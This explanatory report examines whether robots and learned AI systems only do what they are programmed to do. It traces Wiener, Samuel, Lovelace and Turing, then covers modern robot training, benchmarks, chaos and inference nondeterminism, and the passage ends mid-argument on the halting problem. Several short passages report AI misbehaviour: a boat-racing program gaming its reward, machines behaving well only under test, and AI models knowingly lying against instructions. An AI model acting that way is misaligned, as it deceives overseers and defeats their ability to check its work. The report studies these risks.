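# Can robots become unpredictable agents, or do they only do what they are programmed to do?

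## Where does the claim that robots only do as programmed come from?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the control of a computer. The computer runs a program, a set of instructions that determines how the robot responds to what it senses. Since people build the robot and write its program, it is natural to think that it only carries out its makers' instructions. On this view, which this report calls the tool view, a robot has no will or moral sense and departs from its makers' instructions only when there is a fault in its hardware or software.

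Opponents of the claim that robots only do as programmed hold that machines, especially those that learn, can act in ways their makers did not intend and could not foresee. Some also regard certain machines as agents. An agent is, roughly, a system whose behaviour is best understood as pursuing goals, and which would act differently if its actions had different effects.

Both positions predate most robots. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, and Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, debated them in the journal *Science* in 1960.

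### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attributed to ordinary people the opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many took this to mean that a machine must stay under its makers' control, and that they can step in and change its course whenever they like. Wiener rejected this whole attitude.

He began by conceding that people may be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build, sooner or later. His three-step argument depends on the word "later".

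Because machines act faster than people can follow, even one no cleverer than its operator may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing. Criticism then comes too late to prevent anything. Wiener compares this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

Wiener argued that when a machine learns, its designers and operators no longer effectively understand many of the steps it takes to reach its conclusions. His evidence was IBM's work on checkers, where programs that revised their own scoring of moves based on past games could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He acknowledged that the programs weighed a rigid list of factors and were clumsy in the endgame, but their tactics and the weight they gave to each factor could be quite unforeseen.

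Finally, an order carried out literally can ruin the person who gave it. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt him with unsalable bottles without any part of it breaking down, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to old stories in which magic grants exactly what someone asks for, such as "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. His graver example was a machine that learned to fight wars from war games. It might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted.

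The steps of the argument depend on each other, because a literal-minded machine does little harm if its owner can see what it is doing and has time to stop it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles may be unable to stand because the brain gets no signal of where the limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. The main argument does not require the machine to want anything. Wiener came close to suggesting that machines could have wants elsewhere in the paper, where he compared intelligent machines to clever slaves and doubted that complete intelligence and complete subservience could go together.

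Samuel replied in September 1960 to an argument whose best example was his own checkers program. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that people have not put in, "barring of course, an infrequent case of malfunctioning". He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the human programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those as "subsidiary intentions" by rules the programmer specified. He held that to think otherwise, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

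Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than their tone suggests. Samuel could accept Wiener's bottle factory example, because the owner gave a bad order and got bad results. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener's is about whether anyone can understand that behaviour in time to intervene, so both can be true of the same machine.

Samuel's principle also relies heavily on the "subsidiary intentions." Suppose the factory's program, under rules its programmer wrote, derives the aim of buying up all the glass in the region. On Samuel's wording, this aim still counts as the programmer's intention, even though the programmer never thought of it and would have forbidden it. That makes his principle very hard to refute, but only because the owner can no longer use it to predict anything about what the factory will do next.

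Samuel held to his view two years later, calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962). The public was less sure. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune*, opened with humanity's ancient fear that its own devices might overwhelm it.

The fullest record of Samuel's later opinion is a set of drafts and a letter from March 1981, in which he commented on an older paper of Wiener's for P. R. Masani, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh (Samuel, 1981). Samuel liked the older paper. In it Wiener had denied that the machine's dangers came from an independent will, and had called them "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this was still valid. But he wrote that Wiener's later work, and the 1960 article in particular, showed "an almost paranoid obsession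 with the dangers of automation".

In 1960 Samuel had argued from the nature of machines, but in 1981 he argued from their record. He said that Wiener's fears had turned out largely unjustified and that computers had done a great deal of good. That record is evidence about the machines of the time, but it is weaker evidence about later ones, and Samuel himself expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them.

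### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The principle that a machine can produce only what someone put into it goes back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on the Analytical Engine, a machine designed by Charles Babbage. The University of Oklahoma describes the design as a programmable computer, not just a calculator, that would take its input from punched cards. Nobody ever built one at full scale, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 "Notes"*, so Lovelace was writing about a machine that existed only on paper.

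In Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), Lovelace first warns against exaggerating the Analytical Engine's powers. She then writes, famously, that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was thinking of mathematics, where the engine could follow an analysis but could not anticipate any truth. Its purpose was to make available what people already knew.

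Lovelace's passage continues past the point where people usually stop quoting it. In the longer extract in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, she expects the engine to influence science indirectly, because arranging mathematical truths so that the engine can work on them shows those truths in a new light.

Lovelace also did not assume that the person giving the orders would find the engine's workings easy to follow. In her earlier notes, available at Classics in the History of Psychology, she remarks that several sets of effects may go on in the engine at once, each influencing the others, and that even tracing them correctly is difficult. She also explains that the engine can be ordered to replace one process with another if a specified contingency occurs. An operator can give such an order without knowing whether the contingency will arise, so the machine she described in 1843 only follows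 orders, yet its operator may not know its course in advance.

Alan Turing discussed Lovelace's Note G in 1950, in the paper where he proposed testing whether a computer could pass for a human in a question-and-answer game instead of asking whether machines can think. *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (Delacroix, 2021) traces his response. He recast Lovelace's remark as the claim that computers cannot take us by surprise, then rejected it because machines surprised him all the time, as he calculated hurriedly and often made mistakes. Near the end of the paper, he gave a different answer, that machines might learn. He went further in a BBC broadcast the following year, saying that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say the machine had originated it, rather than credit all the originality to the programmer.

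Delacroix objects that Turing changed the subject from originality to surprise, which Lovelace never mentioned. Surprising someone is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something. An artist may break with every accepted norm and surprise nobody because nobody is paying attention, while someone who follows instructions exactly may astonish an audience because the instructions were written to have that effect. Even an attentive mother can't predict her toddler's behaviour, but nobody calls the toddler original for that reason.

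Turing's own surprises were of the kind Delacroix calls trivial, since they came from limits on how much a person can store and process. For Delacroix, originating something requires creative autonomy, which is the ability to question and change the rules one has received. A pupil who has mastered long division has only operational autonomy. The new thing must also start a practice that others carry on. Delacroix concluded that, by this standard, Lovelace was right about the computers of 2021.

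The distinction is sound, though the standard is severe, since many people have never originated anything that others carried on. Surprise depends on the observer as much as on the machine. A pocket calculator surprises anyone who is bad at arithmetic, but that is not evidence that it has a will or originality. Turing's first reply therefore refutes the idea that a programmed machine cannot surprise its maker, but not Lovelace's own claim. An industrial arm that surprises a worker only because of the limits of human calculation can still injure that worker.

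### Bringsjord's robot

The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord gave the tool view a modern form in 2008, in a paper on ethical robots that answered the technologist Bill Joy's pessimism about the future. Sullins's *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* describes Bringsjord's demonstration with a robot called PERI, which either holds a globe, representing a good act, or drops it, representing a bad one. People wrote the program that determines which it does. Bringsjord argued that PERI could surprise them only if they added a random factor, and that the robot would still not have chosen freely because the random factor would determine what it did.

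Bringsjord also considered a robot that does only what it can prove advisable, by standard logical deduction from what it knows. *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (Simon, 2020), a student essay defending the tool view, reports Bringsjord's verdict that people still control the robot in this version, because they also built the system that produces the proofs. Bringsjord concluded that people should worry less about robots than about what other people may do with them.

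The argument resembles an old dilemma about human freedom, in which either earlier causes or chance determine an action, and neither looks like free choice. The dilemma applies to people too, which weakens the argument as one about robots in particular. Sullins points out that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's beliefs and desires, so if PERI is no moral agent for Bringsjord's reason, neither is anyone else. Samuel expected readers to find this second horn of his dilemma absurd. Sullins is untroubled by it and infers that moral agency cannot require robust free will.

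Simon rejects the comparison because nobody picks a child's genes one by one, whereas a programmer determines all of a robot's possible functions, including any random factor. Simon also argues that genes influence behaviour independently of surroundings. If one identical twin has depression, the other has roughly a 50 percent chance of it, against about 25 percent for fraternal twins. But people choose neither their genes nor their upbringing, so showing that genes influence behaviour does not show that people are free. The first argument, that robots are programmed explicitly and people only implicitly, is more interesting. It fits PERI, whose makers wrote the rule for holding or dropping the globe, but it may not fit a machine whose makers wrote only a procedure for learning.

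In an interview for CIO's *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity*, Bringsjord said he was worried about people making machines do evil things and about "the machines doing evil things on their own". His slides on ethical robots propose regulating robots' behaviour with computational logic. Wanting proof in advance of what a robot will do is consistent with denying that it has a will.

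### The tool view today

Nobody writes down each response of a system trained by machine learning, so the simplest form of the view has become hard to hold, and its defenders have adjusted it. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson writes that people determine a robot's goals and behaviour directly, by specifying its intelligence, or, even more indirectly, by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. On her account, the robot's behaviour always traces back to a deliberate human decision. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the more practical point that machine learning "is not magic" and that every successful use of it depends on hard work by engineers who analysed the problem, chose the algorithms and collected the right data.

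Both are right about the facts they cite, but those facts establish only that the machine originates with people. Samuel wanted to show that the machine's intentions are also the programmer's. But when there are enough steps between the programmer's work and the machine's behaviour, a programmer can be responsible for behaviour that no programmer had in mind.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest recent statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They regard AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they reject the picture of AI as an agent that determines its own future. They offer this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation, each of which needs different support. If a robot ran out of control tomorrow,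 that would count against the description, but it would hardly show that people *should* not keep control.

Narayanan and Kapoor drop Samuel's clause about malfunction. They define misalignment as a system working as its makers designed it, or as someone commanded it, when the design or command didn't capture what they intended. Their examples include a boat-racing program that learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-software company Epic, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

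Narayanan and Kapoor answer the bottle factory example with a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it at once. People trust a system with important tasks only after it has proved reliable in minor ones, so over-literal machines should fail early, while little is at stake. This is a good reply when the failure is quick and visible, but Wiener's factory owner found out six months late, and the sepsis tool passed its early tests and then failed in use. Much of the disagreement between Wiener in 1960 and Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 is about how often machines fail quickly and visibly, and how often their failures go unnoticed until later.

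A machine that behaves well because someone is testing it is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading AI models, and they treat it as an important engineering problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, finds the same kind of evidence more worrying. In remarks that Prospect presents alongside their essay, he says developers are pretty sure that AIs have knowingly lied, against both their instructions and the purpose of their training.

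### Four claims in one

The people who have defended the tool view did not all defend the same thing. Four claims run together in it:

1. A robot's behaviour comes from its program.
2. Only malfunction produces surprises.
3. The machine has no will.
4. The machine has no moral sense.

The claim closest to Lovelace's is that a robot's behaviour comes from its program. Almost everyone, including Wiener, accepts this in some form, but it is hard to say what it means when training produces the program. Samuel's claim about malfunction is the most vulnerable of the four to counterexamples. The bottle factory is a hypothetical counterexample, and the boat-racing program is a real one. Even Turing's bad arithmetic counts if a surprise is simply something the programmer did not expect.

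Neither of these settles whether a machine has a will. Bringsjord's random factor would make PERI unpredictable without giving it any goals, and a chess program may still look as though it is trying to win even if a faster computer could calculate its every move in advance. Having a will also does not guarantee having a moral sense, if a moral sense is the capacity to recognise moral considerations and be moved by them. Sullins gives the example of a guide dog, which has wants of its own and praiseworthy habits, many of which a trainer instilled. He thinks the dog deserves some of the praise, but even he credits it with no more than "possibly some meagre moral responsibilities".

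## What does "programmed" mean when behaviour is learned?

A robot's policy is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does. The meaning of "programmed" depends on how engineers produced that policy. They do this in four main ways, which differ in how much of the policy a person wrote.

### Four ways to produce a policy

In the simplest case, a welding arm in a car plant repeats a fixed sequence. A technician specifies its entire behaviour, including every position, the speed between positions and when the torch comes on. The program includes no response to the car, so if a car body arrives ten centimetres out of place, the arm welds where the body should have been. Machines like this are still the norm. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind writes that most robots are either pre-programmed for narrow, repetitive tasks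 or steered through them by a human operator.

Other robots follow hand-written rules with feedback. For a robot that balances on two wheels, an engineer might write a rule that the wheels should turn forward five centimetres per second faster for every degree the robot leans forward. The robot measures its lean and applies the rule hundreds of times a second. The engineer wrote the rule and chose the number in it, but nobody programmed the robot's path across the room, which depends on the floor and on who bumps into it. If the robot lurches, the engineer can still look up the sensor reading, put it into the rule and see why.

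With trial and error, the engineer no longer writes the rule. To get a four-legged robot to walk, an engineer writes a simulation of the robot, a procedure for adjusting the policy, and a reward, such as one point for each metre forward and minus ten for a fall. The policy itself is usually a neural network, a very long formula containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers known as weights. The weights start out random, so the simulated robot thrashes about. After each batch of attempts, the procedure changes the weights so that movements that led to high scores become more likely. Eventually the robot walks. Nobody wrote its gait, and the engineer may never have seen one like it. (Whether the points measure what the engineer really wanted is a separate problem.)

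A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and spoken or typed requests into movements. People choose its design, training procedure and data, and human operators supply many of the example movements, but nobody writes a rule for recognising or gripping a mug.

### One update in a checkers program

Samuel's checkers program is a useful case because it learned in a way simple enough to work through by hand. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Each score was a weighted sum of features of the position, and the program changed the weights as it gained experience.

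Suppose there are only two features. "Centre" is the number of men the program has in the middle of the board, minus the number its opponent has there. "Guards" is the same difference for men still on their own back row, where they stop the other side from getting a king. The programmer starts with a weight of 4 for centre and 1 for guards, so

score = 4 × centre + 1 × guards.

The program has two moves to choose from. After the opponent's likely reply, move A leaves it one man ahead in the centre and one guard behind. Move B leaves it level in the centre and one guard ahead. With a one-man lead in the centre worth 4 points and a one-guard lead worth 1, move A scores 4 − 1 = 3 and move B scores 1, so the program plays A.

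The game then goes badly. A few moves later the program is level in the centre and two guards behind, a position that scores −2. The earlier score of 3 was therefore 5 points too high. The programmer has written a learning rule for this situation:

new weight = old weight + 0.2 × (later score − earlier score) × value of the feature in the earlier position.

This gives 4 + 0.2 × (−5) × 1 = 3 for centre and 1 + 0.2 × (−5) × (−1) = 2 for guards. The next time the same choice comes up, the program ranks the options in the opposite order.

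| | Centre | Guards | Score before the update | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | +1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Move B | 0 | +1 | 1 | 2 |

The programmer wrote the two features, the starting weights and the learning rule. The starting weights favoured the centre, and nobody changed them by hand. The preference for keeping guards at home came from the learning rule and the events of one game. Against a weaker opponent, the same program could have ended up two men ahead in the centre and level on guards. The later score would then have been 8, the new weights would have been 5 and 0, and guards would no longer have counted towards the score.

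Samuel's real program used more features and a more elaborate rule. It learned from its own games and also, according to McCarthy and Feigenbaum's obituary of him, *Arthur Samuel* (1990), from *Lee's Guide to Checkers*, a book of annotated games. The program adjusted its criteria so that it would choose the moves that experts thought good as often as possible. Some of its preferences therefore came from checkers experts, through a rule that Samuel wrote.

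A programmer can easily check a single update with two weights, but judging the play that results from a great many updates is harder. An example is the most famous game played by Samuel's program, its 1962 win over Robert Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints the game with Samuel's notes and later comments by Jonathan Schaeffer. Near the end, the program moved a man off its own back row. Samuel, who had written the program, called this a masterstroke and declared the win certain. Schaeffer calls it a terrible blunder, because Nealey could then have got a king and drawn. Nealey missed the chance, and it seems that nobody pointed out the mistake in print until Schaeffer did in the 1990s.

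Nealey won a rematch the following year and praised the machine, saying that "by sticking to its programmed instructions, it may find an extraordinary move". The machine did stick to its instructions, but they only specified how to search, how to score and how to adjust its scoring, so it had to find the extraordinary move by following those procedures.

### How developers train and run a robot model

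Training a current robot model applies the same idea to far more numbers. The model may have billions of weights, and no person has chosen what each one stands for.

Developers usually begin with a network that has already learned from a large collection of images and text, so that it can connect the word "towel" with pictures of towels. Then an operator demonstrates a task by steering the robot through it by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands. For the openly released model *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the team recorded 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels. With recordings from other laboratories, the robot data came to about 200 million time steps. The team added more than 80 million examples that pair images with text, partly so that the model would keep its general knowledge.

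Each recording also needs a description in words, and people do not always write it. For *Actions as Language* (2025), researchers gave recordings of a robot arm to Google's Gemini model, which divided them into shorter steps and described each one. The researchers checked a random subset for errors and later switched to a cheaper version of Gemini. So most of the descriptions used to train the robot model were written by another model and not read by a person.

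During training, the software gives the network the images and the request from one moment in a recording, and the network produces a movement. The software measures how far this movement is from what the operator did and changes every weight slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers may also add practice in simulation. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Google DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of variations of them for its newest robot model. The company also used Argon to analyse videos of failed attempts and suggest what had gone wrong.

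The finished model runs in a loop. The robot's computer feeds the network the latest images, the request and the positions of the joints. The network returns a short stretch of movement, the motors carry it out, and the loop starts again with new images. For longer jobs, developers often add a second model. Parada explains that in Google DeepMind's system, a reasoning model works out the steps of a task, passes them to the model that controls the movements, and tracks progress. When a person asks for a tidy room, the arm may therefore follow an instruction that no person wrote.

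Many robot models also choose their movements partly at random. If a bottle stands between the robot's hand and a cup, and half of the operators reached around it on the left and half on the right, a model that had learned the average of these movements would knock the bottle over. Developers therefore train the network to represent a range of good movements, and the software picks one. In some designs, the network assigns a probability to each of many small movements, and the software draws from them according to those probabilities. In others, the network starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into a smooth motion. With either design, the same robot can reach around the same bottle on the left one time and on the right another. The random numbers normally come from ordinary software, and engineers can make the robot repeat itself by starting that software from the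 same setting and keeping everything else identical.

The weights usually stay frozen after release, so dropping a cup does not change a robot's policy. They change when the developers train the model again, which may not take long. Parada reports that a version of Google DeepMind's model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Freezing the weights has the advantage that people use the same policy they tested. A robot that kept learning at work could start to behave differently from how it did in tests.

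A robot's behaviour can change even when its model's weights stay fixed. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which each model could practise a task five times and keep only the files it had written, such as notes and code. It then started every scored attempt with a copy of those files. Such practice can improve a model's performance without changing its weights, because its notes become part of its input. Predicting what such a robot will do therefore requires knowing what is in the notes as well as which version of the model it runs.

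### What robots with learned policies can do

On November 10, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model so far. The model's best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers with a 96% success rate (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). A reasoning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

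That is impressive for a robot handling loose parts with five-fingered hands, but it still means one failure in every 25 attempts, so a station handling 500 brackets in a shift would have about 20 failures. The company called the project a proof of concept, and *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that it did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the line moved. The factory result also followed a few weeks of further training. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, said that performance had improved markedly after this training and dropped only slightly on the real line.

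Results on other tasks varied widely. 智东西 reports that the new model served pastries with tongs in 100% of attempts, closed a toolbox lid in 93% and untied a ribbon in 70%, but folded trousers in only 40%. The previous model served the pastries in 5% of attempts and never completed the other three tasks.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, scoring ten attempts at each of ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Yet across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry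 in the washing machine. Few people would predict these failures after watching a robot add on an abacus.

Progress has also been fast on physical robots, although real objects are harder to reset than simulated ones. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot in 16 tasks, attempting each 30 times. It averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, and was the first model to unfold a T-shirt in that test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot ability, above every model built specially for robots, although most of the real-robot tasks it tracks remain unsolved.

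Hand-written control can still be faster and more dependable, especially when a task never changes. But *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a comparison by the data company Toloka, found that GPT-6 Astra, steering a two-armed robot from camera images, succeeded in 90% of attempts at a difficult object-selection test, while a conventional control system succeeded in 30%. One test on one robot does not settle much, but it illustrates why engineers give up rules they can read. Nobody has managed to write rules for messy tasks that work as well as learned ones.

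### Is training just another way of programming?

Defenders of the tool view, such as Bryson and Brooks, can reply that training is still a kind of programming, though newer and less direct, because people set it up and can change the result. If the robot handles brackets badly, for example, people can collect more demonstrations and train it again.

Compilers are a good precedent for this. Programmers stopped writing most machine instructions by hand decades ago. They write in a more readable language, and a compiler translates it into instructions they never see. Nobody concludes from this that the computer has started thinking for itself.

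The reply is correct about where the behaviour comes from. The link to people is especially close when a robot learns from demonstrations, because a human operator once made movements much like the robot's.

Training differs from compiling in how much the makers know about what the machine will do. A compiler must produce instructions that do what the programmer's code specifies, so a programmer who understands the code can work out what the machine should do without reading those instructions. A set of towel-folding demonstrations, by contrast, does not specify what the robot should do with a towel that has a phone wrapped in it. The trained network will still produce some movement, but the developers cannot find out which one by reading the data or their own code.

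*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a physicist's essay arguing for strict limits on AI, contrasts an ordinary program, which is a list of instructions for performing a task, with a neural network, which is mostly an enormous set of numbers that people have "grown" or "found" by repeated adjustment, and whose workings they cannot read. This contrast is a little too neat, because anyone can read the two weights in the checkers example, and a hand-written program with millions of lines can baffle the people who maintain it. The important difference is whether people can work out a program's behaviour by reading it and reasoning about it. For large trained networks, they can do this only to a small extent.

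Developers know a great deal about their robot models, but they learn much of it by experiment. They found that their robot could fold trousers 40% of the time by having it try. From a success rate, a factory manager can estimate roughly how many brackets a robot will mishandle in a month, but not which ones or why. Experts also misjudge what training will produce. The designer of a set of test tasks for humanoid robots told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both with cameras alone, apparently by adding more demonstrations.

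So the claim that a robot only does what it is programmed to do can mean two things. It can mean that the behaviour comes entirely from what people built and set in motion, which is still true of a robot with a learned policy. It can also mean that the makers decided on the behaviour, so anyone can find out what the robot will do by asking them or reading their code. This second meaning was true of the welding arm and already doubtful for Samuel's checkers program, and it is false for a large robot model. In the dispute between Samuel and Wiener, Samuel's point about origins still holds after training, but Wiener's point about understanding becomes much stronger.

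The two meanings of "programmed" separate completely when a language model writes a robot's code. If the model writes and runs a short program to move the robot's arm, the robot may carry out every line exactly, even though no person wrote the program or read it before the arm moved.

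## Can a machine that follows its program be unpredictable?

A machine is deterministic if the same starting state and the same inputs always give the same behaviour. Whether it is predictable depends on who is predicting, what they know, how much time they have and how much detail they want. Much of the tool view's appeal comes from treating determinism and predictability as the same property, which makes it seem that if the program determines what a robot will do, somebody must be able to know what it will do.

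But a machine can have either property without the other. If a robot vacuum cleaner turns through a random angle whenever it bumps into something, nobody can tell where it will be in ten minutes, yet its owner can be fairly sure that it will have covered most of the living room by evening. A chess program with no random element may play the same game again if its opponent repeats every move, but the person who wrote it may still be unable to guess its next move.

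### Small differences that grow

The logistic map is a formula that ecologists use as a very simple model of a population. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and turns it into another:

next x = 4 × x × (1 − x).

Starting from 0.3, this gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, then 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376, and so on, with no randomness. Now suppose the true starting value is 0.3, but someone measures it as 0.300001.

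| Step | True value | Forecast from the slightly wrong start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

After ten steps the error still hardly matters, but by step 20 the forecast is useless. Measuring the start more accurately helps little, because the error roughly doubles with each step. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so a measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

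Mathematicians call this kind of behaviour chaotic. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, points out that chaos prevents any predictor who starts with even slight uncertainty from making precise long-range predictions, however intelligent that predictor is. Statistical predictions may still be possible. For example, from almost any starting value, about a fifth of the numbers that the logistic map produces in the long run are below 0.1, although nobody with an imperfect measurement can tell far in advance which ones.

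This sensitivity affects robots when they let go of things. If a robot drops a bracket into a bin of brackets, a tiny change in the angle of release changes which others it hits and where it comes to rest. While the robot is still holding the bracket, feedback usually shrinks small differences. If the hand drifts a millimetre to the left, the next camera image shows the drift and the next movement corrects it. This makes a well-controlled robot more predictable than many of the objects it handles. The exceptions are close decisions, such as whether to reach around a bottle on the left or the right, where a difference of a few pixels may change which way a learned policy moves the arm.

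### No shortcut and no time

The logistic map is chaotic, but a formula gives its value after n steps directly as sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x), where x is the starting value. Someone who knew x exactly could use the formula to find the millionth value without working out the 999,999 before it.

Many processes seem to have no formula that gives a later state without working through the earlier ones. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) summarises it as the claim that nobody can predict a program's complex behaviour without running the program. Wolfram studied it in cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its neighbours. Even when the rule is short, the only known way to find the millionth row may be to work out all the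 rows before it.

This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because one way to predict what a program will do is to run it. An engineer can give a recorded camera image to a copy of a robot's model and see exactly which movement it would produce. Yampolskiy also cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described only by their large-scale behaviour, without the small details.

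But running a copy takes a computer, and people near a robot have to predict its movements without one. Wiener worried that a machine would finish its task before anyone had worked out what it was doing, and a rough calculation supports this concern. A network with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications to produce a single output. A person doing one multiplication per second, without sleep, would need more than 30 years to work out one movement by hand, and the robot may need a new one several times a second. Knowing that the program is deterministic therefore doesn't help someone standing next to the robot predict what it will do.

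### When the same model gives different answers

Some machines do not even seem deterministic. Language models, like many robot models, usually choose partly at random, but a setting called temperature 0 removes the randomness by making the software always pick the highest-scoring token, which is a word or part of a word. In theory, the same question should then always get the same answer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when the company sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

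The differences began with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, back to 1,000. Adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

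Thinking Machines Lab found that answers to the same request varied because the number of other people using the server varied. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. Many engineers had blamed the parallel parts of graphics chips, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order. But when the lab repeated the same large multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last digit. A server that received exactly the same batches again would produce exactly the same answers. It is therefore deterministic for an observer who can see all the requests, though a user who can see only one may get different answers to it without being able to predict them.

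When the researchers switched to routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower, and in a separate test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Within weeks, LMSYS announced in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, would support the method. Stopping batching is even simpler, but according to *LLM-42*, a paper from Microsoft, it severely reduces the amount of work a server can do.

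Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the tokens a small language model chose when it processed a text alone with those it chose when it processed the text in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, or about 0.2%. None changed when they repeated the solo run. All 62 changes occurred at near-ties, where the scores of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all choices were that close.

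So batching changes decisions that were already close. The consequences can still be large, because the model continues from whichever token it picked. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model solve school maths problems, 53.8% of its answers differed somewhere depending on whether it processed the problem alone or in a batch. They reduced this to 38.1% by training the model to favour its top choice more strongly, but this made it somewhat less accurate. In another comparison, batching changed 320 choices with the coarsest number format, 45 with a finer one and none with ordinary 32-bit numbers, which need about twice the memory and computing. The engineers who run a model therefore largely determine how much it varies in this way.

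### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some researchers argue that prediction has more fundamental limits than rounding and speed. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian write that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed it is impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it, though this is not quite what Turing and Church proved.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case.

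Suppose an algorithm, the checker, could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If the result is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the result is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, either result is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

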